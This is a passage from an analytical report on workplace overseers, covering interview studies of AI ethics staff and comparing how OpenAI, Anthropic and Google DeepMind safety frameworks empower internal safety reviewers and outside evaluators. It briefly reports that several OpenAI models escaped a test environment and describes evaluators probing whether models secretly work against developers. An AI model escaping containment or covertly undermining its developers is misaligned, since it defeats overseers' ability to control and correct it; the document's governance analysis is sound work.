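Corporate social responsibility managers hold a similar position as part of their job. Christopher Wickert and Frank de Bakker interviewed such managers in multinational companies for *Pitching for Social Change* (2018). The managers rarely had authority over the purchasing or production staff who would do the work, a problem that AI ethics staff also face with product teams. They sold issues to executives and to colleagues across the company by learning what each department cared about, adapting the issue to its work and building up allies. What they learned from one attempt influenced the next. The interviews mainly record the managers' view of these relationships, so a colleague they persuaded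 might explain the same agreement differently.

### What each method can show

Surveys reach thousands of people in real jobs and show which attitudes and behaviours go together. They are poor at showing cause, particularly when the same person answers every question or researchers run the survey only once. Vignette studies show cause because they randomly assign participants to read different messages. But the participants have no bonus or deadline at stake and no past quarrel with the speaker. For example, the 45 people in Burris's scenario lost nothing by rejecting an idea.

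Field data come from situations with real stakes. Burris's restaurant managers rated their own staff, and the environmental group at the manufacturer spent years dealing with engineers. But field data also bring back the selection problem, because people choose what to raise, with whom and when.

The research also has weak outcome measures. Only four studies in Nieberle and Fladerer's review used objective or third-party data to measure the performance of employees who spoke up, and their results were mixed. Nieberle and Fladerer also criticise researchers for using "endorsement" to mean anything from showing interest in an idea to carrying it out. A manager can praise a warning and promise to look into it but change nothing, which is a small-scale form of decoupling.

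### One concern, three pitches

Suppose a maintenance supervisor at the factory with the 90-degree rule finds that the night shift ran a press above the limit on six nights last month. She wants the plant director to make sure the press stops next time.

She could argue from cost. Each stoppage loses €3,000 of output, so obeying the rule last month would have cost €18,000. A seized bearing would cost €400,000 in repairs and late orders. Stopping therefore saves money only if the chance of a seizure in such a month is above 4.5 per cent (18,000 ÷ 400,000), and nobody knows what it is. If the director puts it at 3 per cent, the expected loss is €12,000, and he can use her own reasoning to justify letting the press run. The hospital managers in *Moves that matter* thought business-plan arguments worked, but Mayer's slides report no effect for such arguments. Neither study tested whether a business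 case works better when its numbers are strong. This pitch is probably the safest for her because it accuses nobody.

She could instead say that an operator may lose a hand, and that the company's own mission statement puts people before output. Mayer and colleagues' results favour this pitch if the director takes the statement seriously. The results do not show what happens when a company doesn't act on its mission statement. The issues in their studies, such as poverty, were also seldom the manager's own fault. Here the press may have kept running because of the director's production targets, so he could take the appeal as a personal attack. Managers who feel threatened are less likely to endorse what they hear.

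Or she could say that the policy sets a limit of 90 degrees and the press ran past it six times. None of these studies compares this pitch with the other two, though internal enforcers use it most. Burris's categories don't settle how a director would hear it, because it defends the company's policy and challenges its practice. A director who sees the written rule as the way things are done may hear support, while one who sees the night shift's habits that way will hear a challenge. Citing the rule gives her the solid data and ready solution that Detert and Edmondson's employees thought they needed, but it also identifies who broke it. Kellogg's fieldwork at Advent and River gives mixed evidence on whether citing a rule helps.

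Her choice of setting may matter as much as her choice of argument. The evidence suggests she should see the director alone, ask whether the press should have been running at 93 degrees, and have a respected engineer ready to agree with her. A private question is easier for him to accept, but if he says no, she has no record to show the next person she asks.

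## Interview studies of AI ethics and responsible-AI staff

From about 2018, technology companies hired staff to look after the ethics of their AI products, a field the companies call responsible AI. These staff might ask whether a hiring system rejects more women than men, or whether an app collects data it does not need. Their employers had published principles such as fairness and transparency, but few rules about when a product had to be delayed, so the staff usually had nothing as definite to cite as the maintenance supervisor's written limit of 90 degrees.

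*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of these jobs. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms with between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Four others worked in machine learning without an ethics role. They found that published policies, daily practices and outcomes were decoupled. The staff who tried to close these gaps, whom they call "ethics entrepreneurs", had to persuade colleagues to adopt new ethics practices without the authority to require them.

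### Jobs without authority

Product teams were mostly friendly, and engineers told the ethics staff they were glad to help, but fewer acted on the advice. Some accepted a criticism and said they would do nothing about it. Others tried to pass all the work to the ethics staff, who did not know the model well enough to fix it.

Interviewees blamed a lack of support from senior managers. They wanted money for labelling data, a compulsory review early in development and the right to require changes before launch, but most had to manage without them. One director, who was not in an ethics role, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed his company's fairness team because a well-managed company rarely has such problems. Academics had repeatedly criticised his company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew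 at large technology firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and sizeable offices in California. Most were "ethics owners", a term that borrows the corporate sense of "owning" a project, and nearly all said their role existed mainly because of public criticism after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. Their companies had not decided whether ethics belonged with lawyers, researchers or product designers. They also had not decided whether the ethics owner should report to an executive who deals with internal matters, such as the chief technical officer, or one who deals with the outside world, such as the chief legal counsel.

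Metcalf and colleagues trace the weakness of the ethics owner's role to a tendency throughout the industry to assume that social problems have technical solutions, that the most talented engineers will find them, and that the market will reward the best. An ethics owner who wants engineers to cooperate therefore offers them a checklist or testing software. Engineers know how to use these tools, but using them can give "the illusion of completion" while the harm remains. Metcalf and colleagues also warn that a new procedure can backfire, citing Pernell and colleagues' study of risk officers in banks.

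Ali and colleagues focus more on how companies organise work than on what engineers believe. Their explanation is more useful to a reformer, because a company can move a review earlier more easily than it can change its engineers' beliefs. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) took a similar approach in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asking practitioners at major companies which organisational structures helped or hindered them and which they would like in future.

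### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

In the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, product managers controlled each project's time and money, and senior managers set launch dates with investors in mind. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained the model, when a serious objection meant either delay or rushed changes. Reviews during the design stage went better because the team could still change direction easily.

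Some interviewees avoided the conflict by presenting ethics as product quality. One said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them she was there to help make a better product. Her approach goes against Mayer and colleagues' finding in favour of moral language, although a team about to launch may hear a moral argument as an accusation. She was describing what had worked for her and had not tried the alternative on similar teams.

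Product teams also had targets for measures such as revenue or monthly users, and their promotions depended on meeting them. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention had to show that slowing down some activity on the platform would cost less than leaving it alone. He never saw evidence strong enough to convince the company. Engineers who agreed to test their models for fairness asked for a target, such as 80 or 85 per cent, but often neither the law nor the research supplied one.

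Many ethics staff responded by trying to invent their own metric, and the ethics owners in Metcalf and colleagues' study wanted one included in annual staff appraisals. Ali and colleagues doubt the value of this, because trying to measure something that may not be measurable takes time away from useful practices. The count of huddles at Harbor supports their doubt, although Egels-Zandén's review favoured measurable demands.

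Frequent reorganisations caused other problems. Managers continually adjusted the company's structure, much as they adjusted the software. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Reorganisations also separated ethics staff from colleagues who had learned to trust them. Ethics entrepreneurs who rely on personal relationships lose much of their influence when this happens. Advent's residents also changed teams often, but the 80-hour programme applied on every team they joined.

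### One review from start to finish

In an invented example based on several of Ali and colleagues' interviews, an ethics specialist hears that a speech-recognition product makes more mistakes with some accents. Nobody has to let her review it, so she looks for a team that is willing. The interviewees spent more time with teams that cared and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones, so the products that most need review may be the least likely to get it.

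Before presenting anything, a responsible-AI staff member finds out whose opinion counts on the team and makes sure that person will be in the room. She also needs recordings of speakers with different accents, and since she has no budget, she asks the product manager to pay for them. She has to remind the engineers without annoying them, because she will need their goodwill again.

The test shows an error rate of 6 per cent for most speakers and 11 per cent for one group. She describes this as a quality problem that will lose customers. The engineers ask how large a gap is acceptable, and she has no official answer. They also worry that a fix will make the model less accurate overall. The launch is three weeks away, so the manager promises to address the gap in the next version, due in six months.

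A manager's promise to a responsible-AI specialist to run a test can lapse when the company moves the product to another division. The manager leaves the project, and his successor has other targets and has never heard of the test. If a reorganisation has a one-in-ten chance of separating the specialist from her contact in any month, there is about a 53 per cent chance that they will still be working together after six months (0.9⁶). If they are separated, she has to begin again with the new manager or another team.

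A few interviewees worked at companies that had begun to interrupt this cycle. Product teams there had to complete an impact assessment at the start, and a committee had to approve any use the assessment classed as sensitive. Staff mostly liked the arrangement. They had mixed feelings about checklists in general but thought even a routine form could bring in an expert who would ask harder questions. Such a requirement also stays in place after a reorganisation, which a manager's verbal promise may not.

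### Risk to individuals

When a company has no formal process for stopping a product, staff who object take the risk personally, which Ali and colleagues call the individualisation of risk. One interviewee left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch. He would have had to tell the team to abandon the product, with no protection if they turned against him. He said people in that position were often not senior enough to make such decisions.

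Interviewees thought the danger was greatest for staff from marginalised groups. These staff were often the most committed, since some had experienced discrimination themselves, so they spoke up more. They also met more hostility. One woman of colour said that some of the reactions she got at work reminded her of racist and misogynist threads on Reddit, and that she had to stay diplomatic. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Practitioners and the Importance of Solidarity* (March 2021), Rakova wrote that responsible-AI work at leading technology companies had recently produced more public setbacks than visible change.

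The evidence for unequal risk comes from interviewees' experiences and observations. Ali and colleagues did not compare the careers of people who objected with those of people who kept quiet, or the careers of white and Black staff who raised the same issue. Burris's findings on challengers make the general risk of objecting plausible but do not address race or sex.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed software engineers in mid-2022 about whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had worked on. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Although employers compete for software engineers, money and immigration status strongly influenced what respondents felt able to do. One engineer said it was easier to act because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. Another pointed out that Indian engineers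 on American H-1B work visas who lose their jobs must quickly find another or leave the country.

Whether engineers could get a concern addressed also depended on how much of the business it threatened. An engineer who reported an error in safety software for construction cranes got an immediate investigation, since the company wanted the software to work. Another engineer proposed switching off an app's location tracking whenever employees left the work site. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's movements but refused because the change was too much work. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, because it amounted to asking the founders to close the business.

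Some engineers' objections succeeded. One engineer objected to software that identified people from their faces and proposed checking whether two pictures showed the same person, which he thought less open to abuse. He steered the project that way by arguing that the team was too short of staff for the original plan. Another refused to release a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered. But when an engineer warned a client that rounding map coordinates could wrongly deny people flood insurance, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Employers often replaced those who resigned, though two contractors thought their departure had helped end a project. One interviewee thought ultimatums work better when many employees make them together.

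Raising a concern was often distressing whatever the result. Engineers told Widder and colleagues about anxiety and depression, and one had been so upset by his assignments that he vomited in the car park before work. Some found it harder to object to a friendly boss than to a distant one. Ruster's literature synthesis, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists "power to act" among four common barriers to responsible AI.

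### Changes by 2026

These interviews date from 2022 or earlier, before the European Union passed its AI Act and before or shortly after ChatGPT's release. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025, and found that the work had become more formal. In the earlier studies, individual enthusiasts tested models for fairness when they had time, or a team did so after a public scandal. In studies from 2023 onwards, more staff held dedicated posts and followed regular procedures, some companies had set up oversight committees, and a few counted documentation towards employees' performance targets. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) also describes a move from self-motivated advocates to staff formally assigned the work.

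That is evidence of recoupling, though weaker than it appears, because the earlier and later studies mostly covered different people at different companies, and researchers who look for specialists in fairness testing will find companies that employ them. Emmanuelle Vaast, however, interviewed the same 26 AI developers in 2020 and 2023. They thought the industry had come to treat ethics as more important, which shows a change in attitudes but not necessarily in products. Five of the nine researchers on the review work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing.

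More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Deng and colleagues describe teams as severely understaffed, particularly in design, user research and policy, where posts are often insecure. Start-ups do worse than large companies. Surveys of employers are more positive. In the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals and a company that sells AI governance software, 77 per cent of organisations reported working on AI governance. But an organisation can give that answer if one lawyer spends a few hours a week on it.

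Privacy, a neighbouring field with older laws, has firmer staffing figures. The professional association ISACA surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its 2026 report and found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. Half of the respondents expected their budget to fall in the next 12 months. The surveys from the two years may have reached different organisations, so part of the drop in team size could come from who answered.

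**Mandate.** Buckley (2025), in *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession, A Field in Formation (techUK)*, summarises a paper by techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, which describes practitioners as people who coordinate the work of others and are often not its sole owners. This arrangement could spare a specialist from persuading every team by herself, but it could also leave nobody answerable, unlike the responsibility structures that Kalev and colleagues studied. Formal review boards for algorithms remain fairly rare, and Deng and colleagues report that existing boards often lack clear authority or resources.

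Staff now use software for testing fairness and explaining a model's decisions much more often than they did before 2022, but many lack the training to use it well. In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues cite, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results that made the model look fair. Systems that generate text or images are even harder to test, because their possible outputs are almost unlimited and it is often unclear which groups they affect. Better software makes problems easier to find, but it does not give the people who find them more say over the launch.

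**Burnout.** Short staffing leads people to take on work outside their formal roles, which Deng and colleagues name as a major cause of burnout. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes "emotional and moral fatigue" among practitioners who keep raising fairness at companies that prize speed and performance figures. This fatigue may also weaken enforcement, because Lainidi and colleagues found a link between burnout and silence. Among developers in general, more than half of the 421 respondents to a 2024 survey regretted the social impact of a project they had worked on at their current employer, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

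Staff told researchers that legal risk was one of their best arguments for money and attention. Laws could help before anyone enforced them, because companies that expected rules wrote policies and hired people in advance. Privacy ranked first in the four surveys that asked practitioners to rank ethical concerns, probably because companies already had to obey privacy law.

Studies of finance, health care and recruitment were less encouraging. Although discrimination and privacy laws already applied in these fields, companies often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. Deng and colleagues compare this with Edelman's work on equal opportunity offices, and warn that responsible AI may be following the same pattern. Privacy teams also shrank despite long-standing laws, which suggests similar caution. Ali and colleagues' interviewees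 expected regulation to help, especially if it included fines, but they also wanted it to define what counted as fair.

### Limits of the interviews

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to obtain 25 interviews. Many declined because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or their company's lawyers advised against taking part, and four interviewees refused to be recorded. Employers can therefore influence the results by affecting who feels free to talk. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. Former employees can speak more openly, but some will be bitter, and the people with the most serious stories may be contractually barred from telling them.

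Widder and colleagues recruited engineers through social media, programming forums and a developer meetup, and asked specifically about ethical concerns. They say their results cannot show how common any concern is. Interviewees are also hard to anonymise, because few people hold such jobs and colleagues could easily recognise them. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), based on interviews with practitioners in a small specialised field, describes employers, job titles and technologies only in general terms. Such precautions are reasonable, but they prevent readers from checking an interviewee's account against what the company did.

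The most serious gap in these interview studies is that none measured the share of reviews in which an objection changed the product. Kellogg, by comparison, could count the sign-outs in which interns handed over work. One interviewee told Ali and colleagues that, in his experience, ethics changes did not make models less accurate, but the researchers had no measurements to check this. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80 per cent of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that the company did not carry out. That figure does not measure the share of recommendations that failed, because it would include an auditor who had only one in 50 rejected.

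Interviews may also miss successes. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so a reviewer who stopped one may be unable to mention it. More interviews of the same kind would not solve these problems. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Three observed people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. If most of the interview studies had similar trouble recruiting, their agreement is weaker evidence than one would expect from so many studies.

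### Safety staff at AI developers

Most of these interviewees worked on fairness, privacy or other effects of ordinary products. Few, if any, had the job of deciding whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developers' control. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to companies that develop the most capable models, and call for studies inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

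Launch pressure and reorganisations probably affect safety staff at AI companies too. These companies compete to release models quickly, and several have closed safety teams or merged them into others. Finding evidence of harm is likely to be even harder for safety staff than it was for the intern who could not prove that the platform was causing any. A fairness specialist can measure an error rate in a product that people already use, whereas a safety tester may have to argue about a disaster that has never happened.

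Objections may also differ in scale. A safety researcher who wants a stronger filter is asking for something like the engineer's location-tracking fix, which takes time but leaves the business intact. A researcher who believes the company should stop building more capable models is closer to the engineer at the payday lender.

Safety staff may have some advantages, since many companies publicly treat catastrophic risk as part of their purpose and testers with rare technical skills are hard to replace. But a company's public commitments may be a poor guide to how it treats staff who object. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives 8 of 12 companies 10 per cent or less for risk culture. It also finds that the companies' commitments on speaking up vary widely, with Anthropic's and G42's arguably the strongest. These scores rate what the companies wrote, not how they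 behave.

The clearest difference is that safety frameworks set thresholds. When engineers asked the ethics staff whether 80 or 85 per cent was good enough, there was often no agreed answer, whereas a safety tester may be able to point to one in the company's framework.

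## What AI companies' safety frameworks let internal overseers do

A safety tester can cite a threshold, but someone with power over the release has to act on it. The tester's influence therefore depends on who judges the test results, who decides on the release and who can reverse that decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules on these points, and the rules give internal overseers quite different powers.

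### Seven features of a strong overseer

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk according to the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. Managers who run the business are responsible for the risks they take. Risk and compliance staff advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. The auditors report to the board, so the managers they inspect do not control them.

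US prosecutors look for similar things when they decide whether to charge a company. Under the Justice Department's published criteria, they consider whether its compliance programme was well designed, had enough resources and authority, and worked in practice. They ask how senior the compliance staff are, whether those staff can reach the board directly, what data they can see, and who decides their pay and dismissal. They also ask whether the company ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected.

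Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied the three lines model to AI developers and argued in 2023 that they need internal auditors. Auditors could find risk practices that do not work, give the board more accurate information than managers would, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He conceded that auditors add friction and that senior managers can undermine their independence.

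These models and the research on other workplaces suggest seven features to look for in a safety framework:

- a specific trigger, such as a test result, that obliges someone to act
- stop authority
- a reporting line to someone other than the managers whose work the overseer checks
- a budget, and access to the information needed to judge a release
- protection from removal, so that an unwelcome finding does not cost the overseer the post
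- a route outside management, to a board, auditor or regulator
- a written record whenever a superior overrules the overseer

### Who decides on a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every model that might reach a threshold and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed one, the group also reads a Safeguards Report and judges whether the protections reduce the risk enough.

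The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, because it "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

Stop authority at OpenAI lies with the board. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board "may reverse a decision". When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would belong to the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can halt a release even where the framework's thresholds would allow it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards the restructuring as a loss for the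 public, acknowledges that the nonprofit kept this responsibility. It calls the escape of several OpenAI models from a test environment, which the company disclosed in July 2026, the arrangement's most significant test. The committee can use its power only if it hears of a dispute in time. The framework gives it "visibility into processes", but management has no duty to tell it when it rejects the group's advice.

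Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts and interprets the policy. Every three to six months, specialists write a Risk Report covering all the company's released models and some that it uses only internally. After colleagues criticise the draft, the chief executive and the officer together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it.

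On paper, Anthropic needs the officer's approval, so the officer has more power than OpenAI's advisory group. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's account of authority inside firms implies that the officer's veto lasts only as long as Anthropic's leaders choose to respect it.

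The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of these decisions afterwards. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose a majority of its directors. But when a decision rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this approval requirement as an extra safeguard for special cases.

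Google DeepMind gives the release decision to a committee. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" (the company's term for a threshold) needs a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. An appropriate corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. This amounts to a veto, but the company chooses which body is appropriate, and the three councils named in an earlier version were all internal.

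### What counts as reaching a threshold

Some of OpenAI's triggers are fairly exact. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. A model meets one test for the "Critical" level in AI self-improvement if, for several months, it speeds up research enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Models at the High level need safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

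The decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", though, so a high test score does not settle it. Some judgement is unavoidable because testers can both underestimate and overestimate a model, but it brings back some of the argument that the factory's 90-degree limit was meant to prevent.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and loosened its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company argues that if one careful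 developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors can show strong safety measures and its own are weaker. An overseer who wants to stop a release on either ground has to prove claims about competitors, whose work is largely secret.

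OpenAI has a similar clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. The threshold is now met if the company's models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as good, for a ninefold advance. Two such years in one would be an 81-fold advance (9 × 9).

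*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a safety document in which it said it did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The difference affects oversight because Anthropic guarantees outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and so will have a large say in whether the guarantee already applies.

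### Resources, job security and records

None of the three companies promises its overseers a budget of a particular size. OpenAI's chief executive funds the work under its framework, and Anthropic's officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". Access to information is better provided for. OpenAI's advisory group can ask for any further test and seek independent expert opinion. The company's employees can request a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material.

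Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version with all staff with ordinary clearance. Until July 2026, its policy promised the full version to everyone with that clearance. Anthropic expects staff who see the full report to raise concerns if the public version omits too much, so they could help enforce the policy.

The overseers have little job security. OpenAI's leaders appoint the advisory group's members and chair for one-year terms, which they may renew. OpenAI says this helps keep perspectives fresh, but a member who wants another term has a reason to avoid awkward disputes. Anthropic's officer has no stated term or protection. Both companies promise not to retaliate against staff who report breaches, OpenAI in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Anthropic's staff can report anonymously, and a report about the officer goes to at least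 one board member.

Records of disagreement are also limited. OpenAI documents the advisory group's decision and reasoning, but its chief executive doesn't have to record why he rejected the group's advice. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and the officer send the board and the Trust the internal criticism along with the Risk Report and their decision.

Anthropic (2026) also reports some of its own lapses on its web page about the policy. In 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company that changes a rule after missing it has learned something or relaxed the rule to fit its habits.

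### Routes outside management

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal ties to anyone there. They can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. A separate annual outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

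OpenAI brings in outside testers "when available and feasible" if it decides that a release warrants them. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if it judges that a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not reduced.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific trigger | Defined thresholds, plus judgement | Defined thresholds; delay often depends on competitors | Defined capability levels |
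| Stop authority | Advisory group advises; board can reverse | Officer and chief executive both approve | Internal body must accept the safety case |
| Reporting line | To the chief executive | Officer's superior not named | Company chooses the body |
| Budget and information | No fixed budget; group can ask for more tests | No fixed budget; at least 200 staff see full reports | No fixed budget |
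| Protection from removal | None; one-year terms | None for the officer | None |
| Route outside management | Board committee | Board, Trust and outside reviewers | Governments, in serious cases |
| Record when overruled | Group's reasoning, but not the chief executive's | Internal criticism goes to board and Trust | None required |

If OpenAI's advisory group warned two days before a model's release that its filters needed two more weeks of work, the chief executive could accept the risk and release it on time without breaching the framework. The group's reasoning would go on file. The board's committee could stop him, but only if one of its members found out before the release. At Anthropic, the officer could withhold approval in the same situation. To release on time, the chief executive would have to break the policy or replace the officer.

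### The case against a veto

Many companies would hesitate to give one employee the power to stop a release, most obviously because it could cause delays. A veto-holder takes the blame for an accident but not for a late product, so they will tend to refuse too often. Anthropic's argument about competitors strengthens this objection, because a delay may give the lead to a less careful company.

A company could limit the delay from a veto by having it lapse after 14 days unless the board upheld it. If the company made 20 releases a year and the overseer stopped two of them for the full 14 days, the average delay would be 1.4 days per release (28 ÷ 20). This average understates the effect on the company, since the overseer would probably stop the most capable models, which are also the ones the company most wants to sell.

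The risk of capture that worries Schuett grows with an overseer's power, because a chief executive will take more care to appoint someone agreeable. Colleagues may also tell an overseer less if anything they say could stop their project. The board could appoint the overseer for a fixed term and approve any dismissal, but that would not make engineers more open. An overseer who also does useful work for them, as Eastern's health physicists did for scientists, is more likely to hear things early.

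The other worry is that managers may feel a false sense of safety and take less care once somebody else holds the veto, as may have happened in banks that appointed risk officers. The bank studies suggest but don't prove that this danger is greatest where the officer has a title but little standing, so a weak veto may be worse than a strong one.

A duty to give reasons would avoid much of this. The chief executive could still overrule the overseer, but would have to send the board a signed explanation the same day. This would take almost no time, and directors would know when to intervene. The explanation would also expose the chief executive if the warning later proved right. OpenAI could add this duty to its framework without giving up the rule against filibusters.

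### What the law adds

An AI company can now violate California law by breaking its own safety framework. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it, explain how they review risks before deploying a model, and describe the internal governance that makes sure staff follow the procedures. They must publish any material change to the framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law also protects some employees who report serious dangers.

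This gives staff a better argument, because a tester who tells a manager that a shortcut would violate the framework can add that it might also be illegal. But the company still writes the framework, and the law does not require it to give anyone stop authority or protection from removal. Companies also have a reason to promise less, since they can be penalised only for breaking their own promises.

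OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published its compliance document in May and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Under the EU's rules, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the public summary of its safety measures. Anthropic's separate documents cover SB 53. The more ambitious promises in the main policies may therefore be harder to enforce in court than the legal minimum.

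The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, comes closer to prescribing who does what. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. The code adapts the three lines model to the most capable models:

- The board, or a committee of it, oversees how the company manages severe risks.
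- Executives own the risks that their parts of the business create.
- At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and must not also run research or product development.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the system works.

Companies must also give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The monitoring executive cannot also run product development. This rule addresses the AI ethics staff's frequent complaint that their advice went to managers with launch dates to meet. The requirement for assurance is close to what Schuett proposed. But the monitoring executive gets no veto and no protection from dismissal, and companies largely decide for themselves how much staff and money is suitable.

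### The pledge to embed outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can support internal overseers, and the chief executive cannot fire them, but their independence depends on the terms the company sets. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report (METR, 2026). On 9 September, after the models' escape, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, for their audit.

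Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, and had committed Anthropic to doing so. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for OpenAI. In October Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, asked the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group to make sure he kept his word. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they described the pledge as one of "ongoing, employee-like access" and feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to restrict outside auditors.

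OpenAI announced its embedded assessment programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The programme's protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and the terms of publication. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the assessors see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers,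 an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

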